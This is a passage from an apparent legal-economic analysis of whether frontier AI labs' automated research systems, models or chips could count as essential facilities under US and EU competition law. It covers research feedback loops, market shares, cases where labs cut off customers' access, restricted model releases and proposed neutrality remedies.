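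The actual productivity gain since coding agents appeared seems to be about 9% per point. The score of Anthropic's best model rose 16 points between February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

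Still, they expect the effect of each point to be rising, and the 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, which is one of the estimates they list, and research effort grows as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough if the 9% figure is correct. But they also note that research effort is probably growing much faster now that labs run so many coding agents, which alone would raise the threshold. A court shouldn't put much weight on either number yet.

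### Two labs six months apart

The following example is an illustration with made-up labs. Both have fully automated their research and have the same number of chips, but the follower reaches every level of software quality six months after the leader. Both improve according to

dA/dt = g · A^(1+λ−β)

with β = 1, so that r equals λ. The leader starts at A = 1, and g is 1.386 a year, which is fast enough to quadruple A in the first year if r is 1. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's.

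| r | At the start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 20 |

The follower is six months behind in every cell. When r is 1.2, each half-year brings more progress than the one before, so the same six-month lag grows into a large gap in A. After three years, the leader's A has risen from 1 to about 7,400, while the follower's has reached about 370. If A measures how much research a lab gets from each chip, the leader then has twenty times as many automated researchers on the same hardware.

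With r at 1.2, the formula makes the leader's software infinitely good after about 3.6 years. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall well before then. The example still shows why a lag expressed in months can mislead a court. The growing gap would also be hard to spot early, because after one year the advantage is 1.8, 2 or 2.4 times, and no existing measure of AI research could reliably tell these apart.

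A follower that could do research about 17% faster than the leader at any given level of software quality would catch up after three years whatever the value of r, even above 1, because it has to make up six months of progress over 36 months. In this model, that would take roughly 14 to 21% more computing power for its agents. Likewise, a leader with twice the chips would pull away in all three cases. Catching up may therefore depend more on who can get chips than on the exact value of r.

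The example also leaves out learning between labs. Burtsev finds that if improvements spread from one lab to another, the whole field can keep accelerating even when no lab could do so alone. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements inside the lab that made it and 0.4 at a competitor. Neither lab could keep accelerating alone, but across both labs each improvement leads to 1.1 more. A leader that stopped improvements from spreading would slow its rivals and possibly itself.

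### The natural monopoly argument

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarises their argument and rejects it. The argument is that training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. More users also provide more data, which improves the model and attracts more users.

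In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models, where chips and experienced engineers are scarce, and intense competition among models slightly behind. They expected the automation of engineering to make followers less constrained by a shortage of skilled people. But they warned that everything could change if models began to improve themselves even a little. Lasting advantages would then go only to established companies that invested even more in research, production and marketing at the same time.

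Goldstein and Salib argue that high fixed costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. If a company spends $1 billion training a model and $5 billion running it, and earns more than $10 billion, others can afford to enter the market. Google invented the transformer in 2017 and had plenty of money and computers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. They also think user data has become nearly irrelevant, because labs now improve models mainly by training them on hard problems in virtual environments, which engineers can build without any users.

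Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that rivals can fast follow, which means matching a leader's earlier results some months later at a much lower cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. They say railroads would not have been an especially harmful natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen like that in the nineteenth century.

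The railroad comparison is weaker for a lab that wants to be only six months behind. If costs halve every eight months, a $1 billion training run still costs about $600 million after six. Even if costs fell tenfold a year, as in the fastest estimate, it would cost about $320 million. Falling costs therefore explain only part of why it is cheap to follow a leading lab.

The rest comes from settling for a slightly weaker model and from skipping experiments that the leader has already run. Goldstein and Salib rightly point out that capability rises slowly with computing power, so a lab that uses a tenth as much gets more than a tenth of the performance. On the experiments, they acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model, but reply that OpenAI's does too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That is true because DeepSeek published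 its methods, but a rival can't repeat research that a lab keeps secret.

Their comparison of costs with revenue also understates what automated research requires. If final training runs take only a tenth of a lab's R&D computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a $1 billion run comes with about $9 billion of other R&D computing. Adding that $9 billion to their example turns a comfortable profit into a loss at the $13 billion of revenue they give for OpenAI in 2025. They attribute the leading companies' losses largely to spending on research and growth, but research is the activity in question here.

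High research costs favour a few large firms rather than just one. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial loop in which a better model brings in more revenue and investment, which the firm spends on more chips to produce a better model. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual firms. The loop could entrench a leader even if r turned out to be below 1, but it also works for any rival that investors are willing to back.

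On the evidence so far, Goldstein and Salib have the better argument about the models that labs sell. Their essay covers the market for general-purpose models such as GPT-5, not the systems that labs use only for their own research.

### If the best models stay inside

A follower currently learns a great deal from a leader's releases. It sees what is possible, learns from customers' experience what is useful, and can train its own model on the released model's answers. This last method, called distillation, is cheap because the follower pays only for the answers and the training.

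How well distillation works is less certain. Vipra and Korinek describe Alpaca, a small Meta model that Stanford researchers trained on answers from ChatGPT. A Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that such models were a sign that small developers could catch up with large ones. Later research found that they imitated ChatGPT well on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. That work involved small models from 2023, so it is a weak guide to what a well-funded lab could achieve by distilling a current model. Training on a model's answers also would not obviously transfer its judgement about which experiment to run next, which is what a rival lab would most want.

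If the leader never sells access to its best model, rivals have no outputs from it to use for distillation. Holding a model back for three months before release would add about three months to the lag of any follower that relied on distillation. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that growing secrecy was making it harder to adopt the leaders' technology. Google published the transformer in full in 2017, but OpenAI did not disclose even the size of GPT-4.

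Without the leading lab's releases, rivals would follow more slowly and at greater expense, but they could still follow. Engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Chips get cheaper for everyone. Most importantly, other leading labs have their own research agents, which can search for the same improvements without seeing the leader's. Competition from open-weight models, which others can download and adapt, looks more fragile, particularly if their developers rely heavily on distillation.

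A leader that withholds its best models also gives up sales that help pay for its chips, and it risks losing customers if it sells last year's model while a rival sells this year's. A very short delay would suit almost any lab, but a long period of secrecy makes sense only if the extra research progress is worth more than the lost sales. That would be most plausible with r clearly above 1, which is also when rivals would most need access.

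### How far behind the followers are

The lead among the top labs has changed hands often. Goldstein and Salib count four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) that could plausibly claim the world's best model at some point in the two to three years before their essay. None of those leads lasted, but they all predate the recent jump in automated research, so they are weaker evidence about the next few years.

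In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months and about 7 index points behind the best closed models. It estimates that the gap since January 2026 has averaged four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase is too small to establish a trend.

The gap between open and closed models is wider in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and at about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from the outside hosting services that private testers use, since these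 can make an open model perform worse.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leader is today, as in the two-lab example. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an independent index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The 8-point gap may be considerable for research. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, a team with the best closed model gets about twice as much done as a team with the best open one. At 4% per point, it gets about 1.4 times as much done. Either difference would be a serious handicap for a laboratory competing with others, but the team with the open model could still do research.

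Many start-ups would hardly notice the lack of access. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the same coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. By contrast, they say that nobody had used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. A follower can evidently become good enough for many more customers even while falling slightly further behind the leader.

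All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. No public source measures the gap between one lab's internal system and another's, which is the gap that matters most for this question.

### Which facility could be indispensable

The model a leading lab sells is usually not indispensable to a start-up that offers a coding assistant or a customer service agent. Other labs sell comparable models, and open-weight ones can do much of the work. But a slightly worse model could be useless to some companies. For example, a company that tests banks' computer systems for weaknesses might find a seven-month-old model worthless if attackers have a newer one. The company would still have to show that only one lab sells a model good enough for the job, and that no other lab is likely to sell one within the life of the company's product.

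The unreleased internal model is the strongest candidate in the longer run, and the downstream market would be the one for the most capable AI models. It isn't indispensable on present evidence. Several labs train leading models with agents of their own, and people still direct most of the research. Three measurements could change that conclusion:

- Agents would have to do nearly all of a leading lab's research with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's figure in August was 26%.
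- Estimates of r made with the number of chips held constant would have to be clearly above 1, and data or long training runs would have to leave the loop intact.
- The gap in research output between the leader and rivals with similar computing power would have to widen over several generations of models.

The third would be the most persuasive in court, because it compares what companies actually achieve and doesn't depend on a formula. It would also show whether a rival fell behind because it lacked access or because it failed to invest. If rivals with as many chips as the leader keep pace without its model, access to that model can't be indispensable.

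Including the full research system would add little to an essential-facility claim for access to the model. The system's agents and tools are valuable, but they are built for one company's code and clusters, and a rival with an equally good model could use it to build its own. Even if the model were indispensable, a court would have no obvious reason to order the lab to hand over the agents and tools as well.

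Computing power already comes closest to being indispensable, because no one can train a leading model or run thousands of research agents without it. But a rival seeking access rarely needs one particular company's chips. An essential-facilities claim would make sense only if a single supplier controlled the capacity for research on that scale, or if every supplier had committed its chips to the leading labs. Even then, the leading labs would often be the wrong defendants, because they rent much of their computing power from cloud companies.

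A research finding would be indispensable only if rivals could not discover it, or something equally good, before it became obsolete. This is hard to prove while the finding is secret. If a second lab has found the same method independently, the finding is not indispensable, and a court could check this by examining both labs' records in confidence. A start-up or university might show that it could never have made the discovery, but the legal test is whether a competitor of the leader's size could have. If the method works only at large scale, the start-up would also need enough chips to use it.

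Courts would need data that labs mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues list what labs could reasonably publish, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide R&D spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. They also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers would have good reason to answer guardedly if they expected a rival's lawyers to read the results, so a court would do better to rely on surveys from before the dispute.

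## Are the leading labs dominant, and have they refused access?

Even if a lab's system is indispensable to a rival, the rival has no case unless the lab is dominant or, in the United States, has monopoly power. That depends heavily on which products a court counts as competing with the lab's. Surveys from 2026 put Anthropic's share anywhere from 11% to 55%, depending on what they measure.

### What a court would count as the market

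Competition authorities usually define a market by imagining that one company controls a group of products, such as every model good enough for professional coding. If that company could profitably raise prices by 5% and keep them there, those products are a market of their own. If it would lose too many customers, the authority adds the products those customers would switch to and repeats the test.

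Whether a 5% price rise is profitable depends on the company's margin and how many sales it loses. If the company keeps 60 cents of every dollar of sales, the rise is profitable as long as it loses less than 7.7% of its sales. So if a tenth of coding work would move to open-weight models in response, those models belong in the market too.

A price test works poorly for AI models because their prices and abilities change every few months. American and European authorities can also ask how customers would react to lower quality. For AI, they could ask which customers would switch if the best coding models came out three months late.

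### Research that nobody sells

Automated research has no market of its own while labs use it only internally. Nobody buys it, so there is no price to raise and there are no sales from which to calculate market shares. A rival could define the market as one lab's research system, but US courts rarely accept such a definition, which would give every company a monopoly over its own product.

A 1945 case about aluminium gives a little guidance on whether a company's market share should include output it uses itself. Alcoa sold some of its ingots and made others into products. The trial judge put its share at 33% by leaving out the ingots it used itself and counting recycled metal as competition. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand included those ingots, left out recycled metal, and got over 90%. He reasoned that every product Alcoa made from its own ingots reduced other manufacturers' demand for ingots.

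On the same reasoning, a court could count the work that a lab's models do for the lab, which would raise Google's share in particular. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that Google has built its Gemini models into Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and surveys of what businesses pay for models miss this use. But Alcoa also sold ingots, so Hand could add its internal use to an existing market. For a research system that no lab sells, a court would have to compare labs by something like hours of agent work, and no public source does so on a common basis.

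An American plaintiff would therefore do better to define the market as the most capable AI models, where it competes with the lab, and argue that the lab keeps its power in that market by withholding its research automation system. In Europe, the lab normally has to be dominant in supplying the system itself. If the system has never been on sale, dominance depends almost entirely on whether rivals can build their own.

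### Shares of the models on sale

The most widely cited figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers on how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by company size, and checked the results against published financial figures. The firm's next report, *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), shows Anthropic well ahead. It used a September survey of almost 400 decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

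The last row of the table uses a different measure. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which company's platform each of 162 businesses mainly used to build and run agents.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model access, 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% |
| Business spending on model access, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
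| Business spending on model access, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Main platform for agents, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), from an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 very large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Tully and colleagues found a different leader, probably in part because they included start-ups, which Wang, Kahl and Xu left out and which buy a lot of Claude for coding. A court would be wise to ignore both surveys and order the labs to produce their sales records.

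Writers on AI competition also disagree about the size of the market. Ramzanali and Rajan say that businesses spent $37 billion on model access in 2025. The report they cite gives that figure as the total for all generative AI, including applications. Model access accounted for $12.5 billion, and the 40% share is a share of this smaller market.

The leading labs' market shares are lower when measured by use rather than spending. Menlo Ventures found that open models accounted for 19% of businesses' use but only 4% of their spending, because they cost far less. An access seeker would therefore want the court to measure shares by spending, while the lab would prefer use.

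### How large a share is enough

Hand thought that a 90% market share was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. American courts have stayed close to this. The Ninth Circuit wrote in 1997 that courts generally require about 65%. In 1995, it said that a share below 50% was normally too small for monopolisation, but held that 44% could support a claim of attempted monopolisation if barriers to entry were high. The plaintiff in an attempt case must also prove that the company specifically intended to monopolise the market and was dangerously close to succeeding.

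Dominance is easier to prove under European law. Since 1991 the Court of Justice has treated a 50% market share as proof of dominance except in unusual circumstances, and EU judges have upheld a finding that British Airways was dominant with just under 40%, when its competitors were much smaller. German law presumes dominance at 40%.

If Menlo Ventures' figures are right and European customers buy much as American ones do, a European authority could presume that Anthropic, with a 55% share, is dominant in model access. In California, that share would leave the question open. OpenAI's 31% would be too low in both places, but the 56% reported for OpenAI in Wang and colleagues' survey would be high enough in Europe.

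A court would look beyond market share and ask whether competitors could quickly take the lab's customers if it raised prices. According to Wang and colleagues, 81% of the companies they surveyed were using or testing three or more families of models, so many customers already have another supplier in place. But they also found that switching was becoming more expensive.

### Leads that change hands

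Businesses have changed suppliers unusually fast. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 35.9% of the businesses using Ramp's payment services paid for OpenAI in January 2026 and 19.5% paid for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic was ahead by April, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) gives August figures of 43.5% for Anthropic and 39.7% for OpenAI. These figures are hard to reconcile with a settled monopoly, although they are not market shares, since one business can pay both companies.

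Ramzanali and Rajan reply that short leads can still do lasting harm. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each leader enjoys a monopoly's benefits for a few months after a major release and then gives way to the next. They argue that a small head start in a fast-moving field can turn into lasting control, and that this is more likely if models become better than people at improving models.

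Suppose three labs take turns having the best model, for six months each, and the leader gets 70% of sales while the other two get 15% each. Over eighteen months, every lab averages a third of the market, so a court that looked only at averages would find no monopolist. But a start-up that lost access to the leading model in the first month would have to use a weaker one for five more months, and it might not survive.

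The argument is convincing for start-ups, whose customers can leave within weeks, but less so for a rival lab, which can usually wait six months and might be the next leader. It also goes beyond current law, because courts look for power that competitors cannot soon erode. A serial monopoly, in which the lead passes from one lab to another, is easier to address with a rule that applies to every lab in advance than with a lawsuit against the current leader.

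### Could three labs be dominant together?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of spending on model access in 2025 and 95% in 2026. EU law recognises collective dominance, in which several independent companies act on the market as if they were one. This does not require a formal agreement if the structure of the market leads them to behave alike.

In *Airtours* (2002), a merger case, EU judges set three conditions for collective dominance. Each company must be able to see what the others are doing, must expect retaliation if it departs from the shared policy, and must be safe from outsiders who could undercut the group. The labs publish list prices, which partly meets the first condition, but large customers negotiate privately and a new model can change what customers get for a given price. The labs could retaliate by cutting prices. The third condition looks hardest to meet, because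 open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens against about $0.70 for closed ones, as 岳 reports.

The labs don't behave much like a group either. Google lost more than half its share in a year. When Anthropic limited what subscribers could do in May 2026, OpenAI tried to win them over, according to Axios's *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

German law would put the burden of proof on the labs, because it presumes that three or fewer companies are jointly dominant if they together hold half the market. Companies can rebut the presumption by showing that they really compete with one another, which these three labs could probably do. US courts have mostly rejected shared monopoly claims under section 2 of the Sherman Act, so an American plaintiff would need evidence of an agreement.

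### Terms that keep competitors out

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all restrict competitors by contract. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes the terms. Google's customers may not use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI bars customers from using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic forbids using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

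Anthropic's wording is the broadest because it covers applications as well as models. Read literally, it would let Anthropic cut off Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code and has been one of Anthropic's best customers. It could also cover legal and financial software, because Anthropic began offering tools in those fields in February 2026.

Henderson and Lemley point out that all such terms bind only the customer who accepted them. If that customer posts a model's answers online, a competitor can train on those answers without having agreed to the terms.

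### Who lost access, and what they did next

Windsurf, an AI coding start-up, was earning about $100 million a year by April 2025. In early May, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Ramzanali and Rajan recount that less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

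Windsurf still had other models to offer after it lost access to Claude, but some frustrated users left. Its planned sale to OpenAI then collapsed, Google hired its chief executive and other leaders, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later regained access to Claude and offered more than 20 models, with one based on Claude as the default.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Brookings reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety, and that Anthropic objected to this testing ahead of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI had leading models of its own, so it hardly needed a substitute and mainly lost a convenient way to compare them with a competitor's.

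In January 2026, Anthropic stopped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor, which was itself an Anthropic customer. The reason was apparently that xAI was using Claude to help build its own AI. According to an internal xAI memo quoted in Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race*, productivity would fall, but the ban "forces us to develop our own coding products and models". Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that xAI's successor and Cursor had jointly released Grok 4.5 by July.

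This is the closest of these cases to a dispute about automated research. xAI had been using a rival's model in its own AI development, lost access to it, and had a new model within about six months. One example proves little, especially as xAI had plenty of money and chips, but it supports the view that a well-funded lab can manage without a particular rival's model.

OpenAI made the next major cutoff after SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI gave 76 days' notice that it would end Cursor's access on November 12, and it withheld future models such as Astra immediately. OpenAI said that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

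Cursor kept access to Claude and also had Grok. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, reports that developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, though less conveniently. IDC expected the withdrawal to weaken Cursor and strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex.

The Cursor case resembles *Aspen* more than the others do. OpenAI ended nearly four years of voluntary dealing with a company that competes with it, giving up revenue. But a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, which would be difficult because Cursor still has other suppliers.

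### Models for selected partners

None of these customers asked for an unreleased research system. No rival appears to have publicly requested one and been refused, so the closest evidence comes from models that a lab has finished but not put on general sale.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, for the first time, published a model's safety documentation without selling the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company considered it unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could repair important systems before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. The company later added about 150 more organisations.

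Less than three months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Only vetted users received Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations.

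Three days after the June release, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US government had ordered the company to block foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, on national security grounds. Anthropic disagreed with the order but blocked everyone to be sure of complying. A customer could hardly call this an anticompetitive refusal, at least for as long as Anthropic needed to work out who was allowed to use the models.

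Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview included Google, which builds competing models, but not OpenAI or xAI. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic. An excluded lab could ask why Google qualified and it did not. Anthropic could answer that Google and Microsoft maintain software that billions of people use. That answer would be more persuasive if Anthropic had published its criteria and applied them to every applicant, as essential payment systems are expected to do under European law.

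### Would the labs' reasons hold up?

Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got about eightyfold. *The Pulse* also notes that Anthropic was renting capacity from SpaceX and xAI four months after banning xAI's developers.

A shortage explains why a lab rations its service but not why it drops one particular customer. Suppose customers want 130 units of computing power and the lab has 100. Cutting every customer's share by about 23% would close the gap, while dropping a single customer that uses five units would leave the lab 25 short. In Windsurf's case, Kaplan's remark about OpenAI also suggests that capacity was at most part of the reason. After the Ninth Circuit's Invisalign ruling, a US court might let a jury decide what the real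 reason was.

Limited capacity is a much better explanation for a change Anthropic made in April 2026. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped subscribers from running outside agent tools such as OpenClaw on their flat-rate plans but still let them run the tools if they paid by usage. In May, Anthropic allowed the tools on subscriptions again, with a separate monthly credit. The change looks more like a price increase than a refusal of access, and it affected heavy users of every outside tool.

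Claude Code, however, was still covered by the flat-rate subscription. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a user who estimated that a month of Claude Code use could easily cost over $1,000 at pay-by-use prices, when the top subscription cost $200. If that is typical of heavy users, a competitor paying by use could not match Anthropic's price. A European authority could investigate that as a margin squeeze if Anthropic were dominant.

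Security is the strongest reason for holding back Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this reason publicly at the outset and released a safer version within three months, which suggests that it kept the restriction no longer than it thought necessary. Security explains why Anthropic withheld the model from outsiders, but it does not remove the advantage that Anthropic's own researchers gained by using it in the meantime. A rival lab could argue that it wanted the model for AI research, not hacking, and that Anthropic could have offered a version with the hacking abilities blocked from the start. Anthropic would reply that building and testing those safeguards took the time. A judge would probably accept that explanation for a three-month delay but would want much more evidence for a two-year delay.

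**Protection against copying.** OpenAI had unusually good evidence that copying was a risk, since Musk had admitted an earlier violation and now controlled both Cursor and a competing model. IDC says Cursor could collect many of OpenAI's answers to difficult coding tasks, which would be valuable for distillation, but notes that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing them. An American court would very likely accept this justification. A European court might ask whether OpenAI could have monitored Cursor's use instead, though the long notice and users' option to connect their own accounts would count in OpenAI's favour.

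Preventing copying is a weaker justification for banning applications. A term that excludes a legal research tool built on Claude protects Anthropic's sales of legal tools but does little to protect the model from being copied. Testing a competitor's product, as OpenAI did with Claude, also isn't the same as copying it.

A court would also look closely at whether a lab applies its access decisions consistently. Anthropic dropped Windsurf when a competing lab was about to buy it, yet kept supplying Cursor after a competing lab's owner had bought it. IDC thinks Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing power may explain the difference. That is a rational business reason, but it would make it harder for Anthropic to argue in court that it cannot safely supply a coding tool owned by a rival.

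## What would a lab have to share, and at what price?

A rival that won its case would still need an order precise enough to enforce. The judge would have to define what the lab must share, set a price, and find someone able to tell whether the lab was complying. This is fairly easy for a model the lab already sells and much harder for anything it uses only internally.

### Equal use of a model on sale

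The simplest order would require a lab to sell a competitor access to its model on the same terms as other customers. The competitor could then build products on the model again. The lab would keep the revenue, but it could no longer protect its own applications by cutting off or slowing down competing ones. It would also face a greater risk of a customer copying the model.

The Vanderbilt neutrality rule, which Ramzanali and Rajan proposed in January 2026, would create this duty by statute. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and the versions of a model they can use. A lab could still charge more for a faster service, but it could not give affiliated companies priority for scarce computing power, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an app's confidential business information to compete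 with that app. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company had put the needs of an AI developer it had partnered with ahead of a start-up's access to leading chips. A lab would also have to publish its prices, service policies and rules on refusing customers, so that a rejected customer could check whether the lab had followed them.

The rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. It has exceptions for companies controlled by a foreign adversary, companies on federal sanctions or security lists, and compliance with the law. Another exception, for fraud and security incidents, seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it means the statute does not require a lab to protect against fraud, when the aim is evidently to let the lab do so. No exception mentions distillation, so a lab that suspected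 a developer of copying its model would have to argue that refusing service was reasonable, or that a company training a competing model is not in a similar situation to, say, a bank.

The proposal is inconsistent about a lab's own use of its models. Its stated principle counts the provider's "own uses" when comparing how users are treated, but the draft statute protects only customers, including any that the provider owns. A subsidiary that buys model access would count as a customer, but a research team inside the lab would not, because it buys nothing. A lab could therefore use a new model internally for four months without offering it to anyone else and probably still comply, since it would be treating all its customers alike. A rival could point to a broader clause against undue preference for any "person or class of persons", but a court would have to stretch that clause to cover a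 company's own staff. Congress could add internal research to the text, but it would then have to decide how long a lab may test a model before offering it to others.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) focuses on how to prove discrimination. It proposes "neutral inference" (inference is running a trained model to answer requests). The proposal would apply to a lab only if other companies relied on its service for their products and could not easily switch, the lab competed with those products, and it could worsen their service without changing its prices. These conditions are easier to meet than a test of indispensability.

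Such a lab would owe its customers service parity, meaning that its own products could not get materially better service than similar outside products. An auditor would repeatedly compare the service each received for the same type of request, in the same region and price tier. If the gap in the slowest response times or in the rate of refused requests stayed above roughly 15% for seven days, the lab would have to give an objective reason. Suppose 95% of requests from the lab's own coding assistant finish within 4 seconds, and 95% of a competitor's finish within 4.8. That is a 20% gap, which the lab would have to explain if it lasted seven days. An acceptable reason might be that the lab's assistant runs in the same building as the model.

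Besanson and Celani also want transparency about routing, because agents increasingly choose tools for users. If a user asks an agent to review a contract, the lab would record which legal tools the agent could have used, which one it picked, and whether a commercial deal influenced the choice. Finally, the lab would have to offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms and settle disputes quickly.

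Neutral inference does not cover a lab's internal research. The audit compares the lab's products with its customers' products, so it misses a research team using an unreleased model. An auditor who measured response times from outside would not know that a better model existed.

### The order against Google

The most recent large order to share data with rivals, including AI companies, came from the US government's search case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution contracts. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued that December, sets out the exact terms. In a separate case, a Virginia judge has since ordered Google to open up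 its advertising placement technology, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Google must give qualified competitors information about the web pages in its search index and, at least twice, user data behind some of its ranking systems. It must also supply them with search results and adverts under five-year licences. It does not have to disclose its ranking algorithms or finished language models.

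A company can qualify if it offers, or plans to offer, a search engine, search advertising or an AI product that answers general questions. It must meet security standards, accept audits, show a plan to invest and compete in or with the search markets, and pose no risk to US national security. The government plaintiffs decide who qualifies, and competitors must requalify every year. Mehta explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he included AI companies because chatbots had become a threat to search engines and Google might otherwise extend its dominance to chatbots. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

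Google pays for a committee of five technical experts to monitor it. The federal government, a group of states and Google each pick one member, and those three pick the other two. The committee can interview staff, inspect systems and read source code in confidence, so it sees secrets that competitors don't. Members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months. This arrangement would also suit an AI lab, but it would be hard to find five experts on frontier AI research who met a similar condition. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* supports giving the committee and the plaintiffs the leading role. The article argues that Google had more say over similar remedies under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large platforms in advance, and used it to undermine them.

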